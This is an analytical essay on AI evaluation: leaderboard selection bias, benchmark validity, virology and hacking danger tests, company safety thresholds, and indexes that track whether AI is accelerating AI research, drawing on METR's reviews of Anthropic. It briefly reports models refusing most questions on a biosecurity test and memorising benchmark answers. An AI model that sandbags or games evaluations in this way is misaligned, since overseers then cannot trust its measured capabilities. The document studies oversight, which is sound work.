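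Private testing can inflate a score even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer enters ten of them. Each score is the model's true ability plus some luck, and the luck follows a bell curve. A single score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard deviations too high. The chance that all ten scores stay below that level is

0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.50

So about half the time, the best of the ten scores will be at least 1.5 standard deviations too high. Its average error is slightly larger, at 1.54 standard deviations, and rises slowly with the number of versions, from 0.56 for two to about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

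Singh and colleagues tried this on LMArena by entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 points and the other 1069, with four other models between them. The margins of error imply a standard deviation of about 11 points in each score. Two identical entries would typically differ by about 12 points, so a gap of 17 is not unusual. With the same noise, the best of ten identical entries would score about 17 points too high on average.

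Arena (formerly LMArena) objected that the margins of error for the two copies overlap. They do, so the experiment doesn't show that the ranking system is faulty. But a developer that can discard the lower score benefits even when the difference is due to chance.

Arena's stronger objection is that the benefit is small. It calculated that the best of 50 equally good versions would score only about 11 points too high after 3,000 votes. That fits the arithmetic above if more votes have reduced the standard deviation to about 5 points. New votes after the release would gradually remove the error.

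Singh and colleagues had estimated much larger gains with a simulation, but their paper gives inconsistent figures. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from 20. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena argues that the simulation mixed lucky scores with real differences between the versions. It also argues that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

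Arena is probably right that luck adds little to a score once thousands of people have voted. Real differences between versions matter more. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine other models between them. If the developer releases the better version, the higher score fairly describes what customers get. But if voters like that version mainly for its emoticons, it may not be better at anything else.

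The programmer Willison thought Arena's first reply had missed the main point, that private trials encourage developers to design models for the leaderboard. Unequal access makes this worse. Arena replied that any developer could enter as many versions as capacity allowed, and that its policy had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone could test multiple versions, which suggests the existing policy hadn't been clear enough.

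Private versions also give a developer more of the users' questions. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on data from the arena, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

Neither side was neutral. Singh and several colleagues worked at Cohere, which develops models that compete on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Cohere was therefore using the practice it complained about, although it said its private entries on the main leaderboard that spring were part of the study.

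Arena responded by adding a "provisional" label. If a developer tests more than ten versions at once, the released model's score will carry the label until the model receives 2,000 new votes. A developer that tests exactly ten versions would avoid the label, but continued voting would still remove most of any boost the score got from luck.

An ordinary benchmark has a fixed set of questions, so no new votes come in to correct a lucky score. A developer can test many versions of a model in-house, and outsiders don't know how many. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, worked out how much this could matter. Versions of the same model tend to fail the same questions, so each extra version adds less chance of a lucky score than an independent one would. In their examples, 27 related versions call for the same correction as 5 to 19 independent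 ones.

Yang and Chen then checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was too small to be convincing even if its developer had tested only one version. Of the other three leads, the one held by the third-ranked model would stop being convincing if its developer had privately tested as few as three versions.

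## How outside tests define a capable model and a dangerous one

Picking the luckiest of several versions of a model inflates a single score. When every developer reports the same test, the effect is slower but larger, because developers start to build their next models to do well on it.

### Tests as training targets

Without cheating, a team can study a trial model's failures on a coding test, add training tasks that exercise the missing skills, and repeat the test until the score rises. The score doesn't measure how much of the gain would carry over to a customer's code.

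Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that this loop now steers much of AI research. One of their examples is SWE-bench. They describe a common assumption that developers choose training tasks so close to the test's own that the effect resembles memorisation. OpenAI's finding that leading models had memorised some of the answers makes this easier to believe.

Subjects that the popular tests omit tend to get less investment, because training data is expensive and a developer has little reason to buy material that won't raise a reported score. Branford and Kraft cite a study of 20 question-answering tests, several of which had a disproportionate number of questions about men and Western places. Better data on the rest of the world would barely improve a model's results on such tests. The average score also hides the weakness, since a model can miss every question about Africa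 and still score 97% if those questions make up 3% of the test.

Languages other than English are also neglected, since most popular tests are in English and many multilingual ones are translated from English. However, Anthropic's September system card reports two multilingual tests, one of which, MILU, covers Indian languages. Research that produces no score, such as a study of how a system affects the people subject to its decisions, is probably neglected most.

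Branford and Kraft go further and call the outcome a structural injustice. They take the term from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who used it for harms that can arise from many people's ordinary, well-meant actions. A few rich institutions write the most influential tests, and smaller groups have to compete on those tests or see their work ignored. Branford and Kraft argue that the leading companies bear more of the responsibility because they could change this. Their account of the incentives is convincing, but they don't estimate how much other research the race displaces.

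### Whether tests measure what their names suggest

No test measures mathematical ability directly, the way a ruler measures length. A test writer has to define the ability, write questions that fit the definition, and gather evidence that high scorers have the ability. A test that meets these requirements has what researchers call construct validity. The right questions depend on the test's purpose. An engineer may only want to know whether a model gets the calculations right in one program, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare its reasoning with a person's.

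Many benchmark authors skip these steps. Branford and Kraft cite a review by Bean and colleagues (2025) of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half used a disputed definition of the ability they were meant to measure, or no definition. Nearly half came with no argument or evidence that they measured that ability.

A test can measure the right thing even if its developers never argued that it does, so Branford and Kraft go too far in concluding that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading. Their review also covered far more tests than appear in release announcements. Still, it is a good reason not to assume that a test measures what its name suggests.

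Humanity's Last Exam states that a high score would show expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions" and up-to-date scientific knowledge, a much narrower claim than its name suggests. Claude Fable 5.1's score of 65% is therefore evidence of how well it answers questions with checkable answers, which are only part of an expert's work.

Sometimes a grading tool takes the place of a definition. RealToxicityPrompts, a popular test of hateful language, scores answers with a service called Perspective API. Many researchers came to treat those scores as the standard for toxicity, despite the service's known biases.

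Branford and Kraft acknowledge that nobody has a better alternative to benchmarks yet and that science needs some shared standards. Amazon makes the practical argument in its safety framework that benchmarks allow "apples-to-apples comparisons" between candidate models.

The two scandals that Branford and Kraft discuss are also evidence for common tests, at least over private ones. They think the FrontierMath deal undermined the very idea of evaluation, but Epoch AI was still able to run FrontierMath on the released o3 and show that it scored far below the figure OpenAI had announced. No outsider could have discovered that gap if the test had been private to OpenAI.

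The other scandal involved Llama 4. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has since said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different tests. LMArena tested the public version on the same leaderboard, so customers could see that it was weaker.

A flawed shared test is therefore usually better than a private one for comparing companies. But if the shared test is badly conceived, everyone can misread the scores in the same way.

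### One virology test in a release decision

Validity matters most when a company uses a test to judge danger. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), by SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is one of the most widely used outside tests for this purpose. Its 322 questions, many with images, cover practical laboratory work and focus on troubleshooting experiments. SecureBio says the test covers methods with both beneficial and harmful uses but leaves out openly hazardous material.

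Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), even with internet access. TakeOverBench's web page *Biological weapons development*, which tracks such tests, quotes Anthropic describing the VCT as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". Rival companies have few other tests of dangerous capabilities in common.

Anthropic considers a model to have "notable capability" if it scores at least 0.221, the experts' average. Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. Differences of a few hundredths mean little on this test. Claude Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on Anthropic's old version of the test, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 after the company updated it to suit newer models. A change of that size is far too small to explain the gap between 0.58 and 0.221.

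The VCT score is part of Anthropic's evidence on the first of two danger thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. It reaches the second if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new type of such weapon. Anthropic set a reference score for each of its automated tests.

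| Threshold | Test | Anthropic's mark | Mythos 5.1 | Mark reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | VCT | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 | Yes |
| First | Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 | Yes |
| First | DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion | 10 of 10 targets | 1 of 10 | No |
| Second | RNA design and prediction | Better than 75% of human participants | Above the mark on both parts | Yes |
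| Second | Virus shell prediction | Better than a standard protein model | Above the mark | Yes |

From the first three rows and its wider evidence, Anthropic concluded that the model's capabilities "may cross" the first threshold. In the document's opening summary, Anthropic judges that the model has these capabilities, but it later writes that it's difficult to say so with full confidence.

The difference had little practical effect. Anthropic had already treated earlier models as if they had crossed the threshold, and it applied the same kinds of protection to this one, including filters that block dangerous requests as they arrive. The VCT score supported that decision, but a score of 0.40 or 0.70 would almost certainly have led to the same protections.

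The model passed the marks on both of Dyno Therapeutics' automated tests for the second threshold, which suggested danger, but Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed that threshold. Anthropic called the automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" and relied mainly on specialists who had tried to plan attacks with the model's help.

These experts rated the model's usefulness from 0 to 4, where 4 meant it gave rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning the model's help saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given any Anthropic model a 4. Reviewers complained that the model seldom had new ideas, misjudged which plans were practical, presented guesses as figures and sometimes misreported what other scientists had found.

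Some of the human evidence suggested the opposite. In one exercise, teams that each paired a biologist with an AI specialist had 16 hours to plan a defence against a crop disease. Independent graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of general biologists from those of plant disease specialists, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The exercise covered only planning and involved a handful of teams, so it's weak evidence about weapons, but it is relevant to whether a model can replace scarce expertise.

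Anthropic weighed these findings against each other and admits some uncertainty about the result. Most of the human testing used an earlier version of the model with its safety training removed, and that version may have made more mistakes than the final one. Partly because of this uncertainty, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 stricter biological protections than it gives its weaker models.

The expert reviews are probably better evidence than a multiple-choice score, but they're less independent. Outsiders wrote the VCT and measured the expert average. Anthropic's staff took part in the reviews alongside outside experts, and Anthropic decided how much weight to give the ratings. Nobody outside can rerun those conversations as they could a test.

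### Why a low score is better evidence than a high one

Making a weapon takes materials, equipment, practical skill and time as well as laboratory knowledge, and a set of questions can't show whether a model would help with all of them. A model that lacks the knowledge is unlikely to be much help, but having it may still not be enough. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes low scores on such tests as a good sign that risk is low, and high scores as "highly ambiguous". Epoch AI gives the VCT more credit than most such tests because it is so difficult and covers practical know-how that people seldom write down.

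Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model could help an amateur build a weapon. A model with that ability would pass the test 95% of the time, but 70% of models without it would pass too. The chance that the model is dangerous then becomes

after a pass: (0.10 × 0.95) / (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.70) ≈ 13%

after a fail: (0.10 × 0.05) / (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.30) ≈ 2%

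Failing cuts the estimated danger to about a fifth, while passing raises it by only three points.

A low score is reassuring only if the model tried to answer. On another SecureBio test, which covers work with dangerous pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions but did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on those it answered. SecureBio therefore also calculates scores without the refused questions. Anthropic runs some of its biology tests on a version of the model without safety training, though even that version occasionally refuses.

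*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite solved only 15% of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, an outside test, even with guidance. That is fairly good evidence of low risk, and Amazon backed it up with manual tests on realistic networks.

The same model scored 0.29 on the VCT, above the experts' average. That would count as notable capability by Anthropic's mark. Amazon still judged the model to be within its safety threshold, which is about whether a model would enable a non-expert to reliably produce and use a weapon.

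The two companies don't strictly contradict each other, because Anthropic doesn't treat its mark as proof of danger either. Amazon also had stronger evidence than the VCT. An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, ran a study with nearly 800 participants and concluded that the model was below the overall threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The study found that the model meaningfully improved the technical side of planning radiological attacks, and Amazon added protections in response. The automated weapons tests that Krishna and colleagues list cover only biology and chemistry, so even a very low score on them couldn't have ruled out this problem.

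### When every model is past the mark

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the VCT. It scored 52.0%, better than every expert who had taken the test. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored all the experts, and Amazon's much weaker Nova 2.0 Lite had passed their average. If 99% of new models would pass the mark whether or not they could help build a weapon, a pass would leave the 10% estimate in the example above unchanged.

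A developer can still use the test after that to compare a new model with its predecessor, and an unexpectedly low score may reveal refusals or a faulty set-up. But the mark no longer helps a company decide which models need protection.

Test makers can write harder questions, though these may not stay hard for long either. SecureBio's World Class Bio has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of experts have. GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on it and beat every expert except one, who had answered only two questions. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning in Stanford University's annual AI Index that tests meant to stay difficult for years are now saturated within months.

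Companies can also act without proof that a model is dangerous. In a statement quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic said it added stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because "clearly ruling out" the risk was no longer possible. In 2026, OpenAI similarly announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical hacking capabilities, the more serious level in its framework. This is a sensible way to use tests that are better at ruling out danger than proving it, though someone still has to judge how much doubt justifies acting.

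Anthropic also plans to retire an outside biology test, SecureBio's DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion, which measures whether a model can design DNA that gets past DNA manufacturers' safety checks. It plans to do so because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the DNA would work biologically, not because models have mastered the test. The automatic grading may reject some valid answers and accept designs that would do nothing.

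If so, the test can't reliably rule danger out or reveal it. It was also the only test in the table above on which Mythos 5.1 scored below the mark. A company that only wanted to look safe would have kept it, so Anthropic's objection is probably sincere. But once Anthropic drops the test, the model will already have passed the mark on every automated biology test left in the company's set.

### Who chose the numbers

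The invented company Alder tied its threshold for dangerous hacking to a score of 70%. Real companies usually describe their thresholds in words instead. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) found that most frameworks define their biological thresholds in nearly the same way, by whether a model would significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, make or use a biological threat. The numbers, where companies publish any, differ much more.

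| Company | Document | Published number | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | System card, September 2026 | 0.221 on the VCT counts as notable | Anthropic, from the experts' measured average |
| xAI | Framework, December 2025 | Dishonest less than half the time on MASK, an outside honesty test | xAI |
| xAI | Framework, December 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions | xAI, on a test it developed with SecureBio |
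| xAI | Framework, June 2026 | None | – |
| Amazon | Framework, 2025 | None; thresholds in words | – |
| OpenAI | Framework, April 2025 | None; thresholds in words | – |
| Google DeepMind | Framework, April 2026 | None in its risk assessment process; "alert thresholds" without values | – |

The VCT's makers used the 22.1% to describe how virologists performed, and Anthropic chose to use it as a warning mark for models. It could have chosen a different kind of mark, as it did on the RNA test, where it set one at the 75th percentile of human participants and another at the best participant's score. Mythos 5.1 would probably have passed a stricter VCT mark too, since GPT-5.5 beat every expert in SecureBio's own run with a slightly lower score than Mythos 5.1's.

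xAI (2025) named four outside tests of dangerous knowledge and skill in its December framework, including the VCT and Cybench, but attached no number to any of them. Its 1-in-20 limit was for answers to forbidden questions, so it tested whether the protections worked and not what the model knew. The limit on dishonesty was lenient, because a model that lied in 49% of the cases would have met it. Still, anyone with access to a model and the MASK test could have checked that second limit.

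xAI (2026) dropped both numbers in June, along with the names of all the outside tests. On weapons, the company now commits itself only to the statement that it "may utilize public and internal benchmarks". Outsiders no longer have a published figure to hold it to, whatever figures it uses internally.

Worded thresholds have an advantage over fixed scores, which go out of date, because a company can include new evidence, as Amazon did with its human study. But they also leave more to the company's discretion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which is still in use, has a "High" threshold for biology, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches it if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. No test score could settle whether assistance is meaningful, so OpenAI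 has to decide.

Outside reviewers want companies to make firmer commitments. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, criticizes updated frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance, and the median score was 18%. The reviewers chose their own criteria too, but they published reasons for every score, so readers can dispute them.

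Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets alert thresholds below its critical levels, and a model that reaches one triggers a closer look. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on protections.

This kind of early warning is a good use of a benchmark, because a false alarm leads only to some extra investigation. But Google sets the alert thresholds itself, and may change one if a model reaches it while Google judges the model to be far from the critical level. The change could reasonably correct a threshold that was too low, or it could be a way to avoid an inconvenient alarm, and outsiders who don't know the threshold can't tell which. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework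 v3.1*, a newsletter review of the latest version, welcomes several changes but objects that the framework still depends on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

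## The Epoch Capabilities Index and Anthropic's own version of it

A score on a single test stops being useful once every new model passes the test. Epoch AI tries to avoid this problem by combining many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it updates as new results come in. Anthropic has built its own version of the index, which it uses to help judge whether AI has sped up AI research enough to cross one of the company's danger thresholds.

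### How the index works

Testers rarely run every model on the same benchmarks, so the models' average scores are not directly comparable. Epoch AI therefore uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, where the same problem arises when students sit exams of different difficulty. Epoch compares a model's ability to a chess player's rating and a benchmark's difficulty to a chess puzzle's rating.

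Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. Each model has an ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's ability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score rises around that point. Epoch's example uses two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4, WeirdML (a set of unusual machine-learning tasks) and ARC-AGI (a grid-puzzle test).

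| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

The formula also works backwards, from a score to an ability. Suppose one model has taken only WeirdML and scored 59%, and another has taken only ARC-AGI and scored 25%. Their abilities are

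145.4 + ln(0.59/0.41)/0.08 ≈ 150

145.4 + ln(0.25/0.75)/0.21 ≈ 140

The first model is about ten points ahead, although the two have no test in common.

This requires knowing the difficulties, which Epoch infers by comparing the scores of models that have taken several tests. If a third model scores 50% on one test and 20% on another, and both tests have a slope of 0.1, the second test must be ln(0.80/0.20)/0.1 ≈ 14 points harder. Epoch estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each model a range that should contain its true ability with 90% probability. It leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% carry little information. Finally, it rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

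The scale is defined so that ten extra points always multiply the odds of success on a given test by the same factor, about 2.2 on WeirdML and 8.2 on ARC-AGI. This is a sensible convention, but another scale could fit the same scores just as well and spread the strongest models further apart, which would make progress seem to be speeding up more. Any claim that progress has doubled therefore depends on the choice of scale, a limitation that IQ scores share.

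The index also assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. Epoch has found a second pattern in benchmark scores, which it named "Claudiness" because the pattern sets Anthropic's models apart from others. A Claude model's place on the index therefore depends partly on which benchmarks the index includes.

The method was designed partly to detect changes in the speed of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, mentions the automation of AI research as a possible cause of such a change. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. That roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Progress has therefore nearly doubled in speed before for reasons that had little to do with AI doing the research,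 so a faster rise in the index is not enough to establish its cause.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic introduced its version, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It uses Epoch's formula, but most of its data about Claude does not come from Epoch. Anthropic combined Epoch's public dataset, which supplies most of the roughly 300 models in the fit, with results from hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The two datasets are only weakly linked because they have few models and tests in common.

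The September card gives these values for Anthropic's three strongest models at the time.

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160.73 | 157.35 to 167.11 | 64 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 159.46 | 156.30 to 165.46 | 97 |

Comparing Mythos 5.1's 161.98 with the score of another company's model on Epoch's public leaderboard would be meaningless. Both indexes set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, but they use different tests to score other models relative to it. Epoch also fixes GPT-5 at 150, while Anthropic mentions no second fixed point, so a point on Anthropic's index may be larger or smaller than a point on Epoch's. Even Anthropic's own values shift slightly from one card to the next, because the company adds data and refits the whole index.

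The intervals aren't comparable either. Anthropic refits the index 100 times on random 80% subsets of its benchmarks and reports the range that covers 95% of the results. This range shows how much the score depends on individual benchmarks in Anthropic's collection, but not how the score would change with benchmarks Anthropic never collected. Leaving out only a fifth of the benchmarks each time also tends to produce narrow intervals. For a simple average, the interval would be about half as wide as the usual interval for sampling error.

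Anthropic says the choice of benchmarks is its greatest uncertainty, and that another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It includes the capability tests it regularly tracks, which is better than picking tests after seeing the results. But a company's researchers are likely to try to improve on the tests it tracks. Most of the tests Anthropic tracks were also too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

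As Anthropic points out, anyone can apply the method to public scores. But that would produce a different index, which couldn't confirm or refute the 161.98 figure.

### The bend in April 2026

The index matters because of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, a model crosses the threshold for automated AI research if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to the automation of research. Anthropic's working figure for dramatic acceleration is a doubling.

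To check whether the rate of progress has doubled, Anthropic plots each record-setting Claude model's score against its date. It fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the later ones, then divides the second slope by the first. The ratio depends on where the second line begins. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.3. The higher ratio depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score, since Anthropic announced that model only two months after Opus 4.6.

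Anthropic checked the bend in its index by removing groups of tests and models. It also refitted the index using only the data available at each past release, to see whether every new model had looked like a break from the trend at the time. It accepted that its progress had sped up in the period before Mythos Preview, but gave four reasons for not attributing a doubling to AI.

The main reason was that staff who made the advances said in interviews that they had no significant help from AI. If true, this settles the matter for that model. Anthropic admits that this is also the reason outsiders are least able to check, because the details are commercially sensitive, though it gave some outside reviewers more information.

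Anthropic also argued that the bend in the index reflected work done with earlier models, so it couldn't show what Mythos Preview would contribute to the next ones. That is correct, but it means the index can only detect an acceleration after it has begun, which is a serious weakness in a warning system.

The third argument was about productivity. In a survey, technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be with no AI. Research also needs computing power to test ideas, so Anthropic calculated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Doubling it through productivity alone would take gains roughly ten times as large. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this arithmetic. It estimates that a true fourfold speed-up of research labour would make progress about 1.75 times as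 fast, already close to the threshold. But it considers a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely, so the disagreement is more about how far away the threshold is than whether Mythos Preview had crossed it.

Finally, when Anthropic looked into early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, they turned out to be less significant than first reported. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that came from a person. Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

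### A single jump or a faster climb

Anthropic could use later models to check whether the faster pace had lasted. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the old trend. Claude Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was only about 1 point above it, but it was a less capable model, so this was weak evidence about how fast Anthropic's best models were improving. By September, Anthropic had three newer models near the top of its index, and it concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was "a one-time event" that had raised the whole trend line, and that progress had since continued at its earlier rate.

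The data could barely support that conclusion. Mythos 5.1 came out about five months after Mythos Preview, and in that time a rate of 28.8 points a year would add only about 5 points more than a rate of 15.5. Mythos 5.1's interval is nearly 11 points wide. Some of the uncertainty affects all the models in the same way and cancels out when they are compared, so the newer scores have some value. Still, in September a single jump would have looked much like a lasting acceleration.

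The index can also miss the abilities that matter most for research. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased internal model called Model 2. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it was only 1.5 points ahead on the AECI, or about a month of progress. But on CoBench, the in-house test built from Anthropic's past faults, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built the model for internal work and didn't bother to give it many general skills. If so, a company could speed up its research considerably without its best research model scoring much higher on the index.

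### METR's test of Mythos 5.1

Besides using the index, Anthropic cites METR's findings in its card for Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own. METR, which called its work preliminary, had ten business days with the model and could see its written reasoning. But METR's main evidence came from Anthropic: the 212 benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with one member of staff. METR also used a source that it couldn't disclose.

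METR ran three tests of its own. In one, Mythos 5.1 had to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget. It did markedly better than Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, though METR thought Anthropic might have trained it on similar tasks. The other two tests, an open-ended research project with a written report and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments, required more judgement. Mythos 5.1 was still below expert level on both.

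METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but would noticeably speed up researchers. This is useful outside support for Anthropic's view that the model couldn't replace its staff. It is much weaker support for Anthropic's view on acceleration, because METR didn't estimate how much faster the model made research and considered Anthropic's method for estimating this outside the scope of its work. METR also stated that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold", but this appears in a footnote 40 pages into the card and not in the opening summary.

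### METR's estimate for November

A second METR investigation did address the speed of research. From August to October 2026, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's data on computing power, staffing, AI use and model performance, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR found that progress on the AECI has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

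The earlier period was already fast, since it began just before the acceleration that Epoch had found in April 2024. A single jump also can't easily explain the new figure. In the spring, Anthropic estimated the old trend at 13.6 points a year. An extra 5.8 points would make one year look about 1.4 times as fast as that, well short of 1.9. The comparison is rough because the two estimates come from different versions of the index, but it suggests that Anthropic's explanation in September was incomplete.

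METR also ran other reasonable analyses, which gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later gains and mean that the true acceleration was smaller than 1.9. Or Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals, an explanation more favorable to Anthropic. There is no public way to tell which explanation is right.

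The cause of the acceleration is even less certain than its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025.

Much of the support for these judgements is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the removals protected information that could help competitors. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question, but it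 would have allowed other researchers to disagree with both METR's reading and Anthropic's.

### Whether 1.9 is close enough to 2

Anthropic's September card looked for a "sustained, AI-attributable 2× acceleration". METR's 1.9 is slightly below that, and only part of it comes from AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

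On this reading, the total speed-up would have to reach 2.25 before AI's share amounted to a doubling.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the policy differently. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the investigation and was giving a personal opinion. By Cotra's account, the policy has two conditions. Anthropic must either observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI caused the acceleration, though AI doesn't have to account for the full doubling. Cotra concludes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already.

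The choice between these readings matters more than the difference between 1.9 and 2, which is much smaller than the index's uncertainty. Cotra's reading is better for a warning system, because a company that waits until it can separate AI's contribution from everything else will always be late, since that separation depends on guesswork.

Anthropic had also been less certain in private than in public. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators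 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a warning should come before the danger. METR (2026) also found that the argument in Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey and overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI fully automated it.

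In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and again decided that the threshold did not apply.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objected under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", citing METR's estimate of 1.9 and a possible value of up to 3. Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for the risk from automated research. Mowshowitz accepted the company's decision on biological weapons and, tentatively, its view that the risk from a misaligned model remained low, but criticized Anthropic more broadly for gathering a lot of data and then deciding by feel, without publishing the number that would have changed its mind.

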